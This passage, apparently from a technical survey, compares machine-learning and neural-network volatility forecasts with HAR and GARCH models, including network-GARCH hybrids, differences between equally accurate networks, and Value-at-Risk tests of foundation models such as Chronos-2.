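Their best windows were much shorter than the 13 years that Christensen and colleagues used, which let the 2008 crisis influence HAR's coefficients throughout the test. But Christensen and colleagues report broadly similar results with training samples of 1,000 and 2,000 days, so window length alone is unlikely to explain their gains. The best version of HAR also depends on the sample, since the extended HAR models beat the plain HAR comfortably with 1,000 days of training data, whereas most did not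 in the main test.

Rafael Branco, Alexandre Rubesam and Mauricio Zevallos found similar results outside the United States in *Forecasting realized volatility* (2024). On ten stock indices from around the world, neural networks and tree ensembles did not significantly outperform linear HAR models. Kilic notes that Branco, Rubesam and Zevallos kept the networks' architectures fixed. More tuning might have helped, but the networks on the Dow Jones shares beat HAR with very little tuning, so a lack of tuning is probably not the main reason the results differ.

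These studies suggest that machine learning adds little beyond a well-estimated HAR model when the only input is past volatility. Gains are more plausible when the model has informative new predictors and its training data include a crisis. The evidence for large gains comes mainly from one calm period, so new claims are more convincing with separate results for crises.

### Networks that contain a GARCH equation

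Some researchers combine the two approaches by putting a GARCH equation inside a network, as Wei and colleagues do in their recurrent model. A simple version is

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\alpha e_t^2+\beta\sigma_t^2+g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a correction that the network calculates from past returns or other inputs, with some limit to keep the variance positive. If the correction is always zero, the model is GARCH(1,1).

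The GARCH part gives the network a sensible way to respond to events outside its training data. In the earlier example, with $\alpha=0.08$, a return 10 percentage points from its mean raises the next day's variance from 1 to 8.92, even if the training data contain no such move. A random forest trained on calm years could not do this. The hybrid also has fewer patterns to learn, because the GARCH equation already accounts for volatility clustering.

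Beating GARCH(1,1) is still weak evidence that the network has found anything new. Suppose the true process is the earlier GJR example, in which the variance is 0.45 above the GARCH(1,1) forecast after a surprise loss of 3 percent and 0.45 below it after a surprise gain of the same size. A network that learns this difference will beat GARCH(1,1), but so would a GJR model, which adds only one coefficient.

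An early study by Glen Donaldson and Mark Kamstra, *An artificial neural network-GARCH model for international stock return volatility* (1997), compared their hybrid with a tougher set of benchmarks, GARCH, EGARCH and GJR, on stock returns in London, New York, Tokyo and Toronto. The hybrid's out-of-sample forecasts encompassed those of the other models, so adding the other forecasts brought no improvement. This is better evidence for the network than beating GARCH(1,1) alone would be, although the study predates the common use of realized variance.

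A modern test should also include the same network without the GARCH equation, to measure how much the combination adds. It should compare any network that receives realized variance, including a hybrid, with HAR and Realized GARCH.

### Equal errors from different forecasts

Networks with almost the same accuracy can make noticeably different forecasts. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2024. They estimated each day's variance from the opening, high, low and closing prices, and forecast the logarithm of the next day's variance. They trained four types of network with each of three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters, and repeated each combination 13 times. The test set contained 564,795 observations.

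The errors were very close, and 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests. HAR, here with weekly, monthly and quarterly averages, had the lowest normalized mean squared error, at 0.567, compared with 0.575 for the best network. This extends the evidence in HAR's favour to variance estimates from daily price ranges.

To test whether the optimizer changes the forecasts, Cortesi and colleagues also trained networks with different optimizers from the same starting parameters, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from different optimizers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either optimizer. The typical difference between two forecasts was 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7 percent. The networks also differed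 in how they weighted recent and older data, so one network's weights are poor evidence about how market volatility behaves.

These differences matter little for accuracy. For two forecasts $f$ and $g$ of an outcome $y$,

$$\left(\frac{f+g}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(f-y)^2+(g-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(f-g)^2}{4}.$$

If two equally accurate forecasts typically differ by 17 percent of the forecast error, averaging them reduces the mean squared error by $0.17^2/4$, or about 0.7 percent, which is a useful but small improvement.

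When Cortesi and colleagues ranked shares by forecast volatility to build portfolios, turnover varied by up to 58 percent between models with similar returns for their risk before trading costs. If trading costs 0.1 percent of the amount traded, trading 10 times a portfolio's value in a year costs 1 percent of that value, and 58 percent more turnover raises the cost to 1.58 percent. An investor choosing between equally accurate models should therefore compare the cost of their turnover, and train each model several times to see how much its turnover varies.

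### Value-at-Risk and foundation models

More accurate volatility forecasts do not always produce better measures of risk. Christensen and colleagues calculated a 5 percent Value-at-Risk (VaR) for each Dow Jones share. With only HAR's lags, the best network's quantile loss was 1.5 percent lower than HAR's, and the extra predictors widened the gap to 3.5 percent. But the networks did worse than HAR on a coverage test, which checks whether losses exceed VaR as often as they should. With the lags alone, the test rejected HAR on 5 of the 29 shares, the two-layer network on 15 and the random forest on 20. With the extra predictors, the numbers were 5, 8 and 14.

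The differences were also small on the S&P 500. With a growing training sample, returns fell below Kilic's one-day 1 percent VaR on between 0.99 and 1.28 percent of days, depending on the model. By his measure of what volatility forecasts are worth to an investor, HAR scored 3.907 percent of wealth and the machine-learning models scored between 3.902 and 3.906 percent. A bank or investor would hardly notice such differences at this horizon.

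Many foundation models forecast quantiles directly, so they can forecast VaR without estimating a volatility equation for each asset. In a 2026 test, Amazon's Chronos-2 matched GJR-GARCH on VaR before calibration. This is a respectable result for a general-purpose model, since GJR-GARCH captures both volatility clustering and the leverage effect. It means Chronos-2 can replace a standard model for VaR forecasting, but it doesn't show an improvement over one.

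Calibrating a VaR means using past exceptions to adjust later forecasts, for example by multiplying each one by a constant. Suppose a GJR model forecasts volatility perfectly but assumes normal innovations, while the true ones follow a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom. Returns will fall below its 1 percent VaR on about 1.5 percent of days, and making the VaR 10 percent larger corrects this. A foundation model that beats the uncorrected version may therefore improve on it no more than multiplying by a constant would. Filtered historical simulation, the method behind both sets of VaR results above, makes this correction by using the quantiles of past standardized returns.

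A fair test calibrates both models on the same earlier data and compares their quantile losses and exception rates. It should also use returns that postdate the foundation model's training data. Leakage is especially harmful here because a VaR score depends heavily on a few days of large losses.
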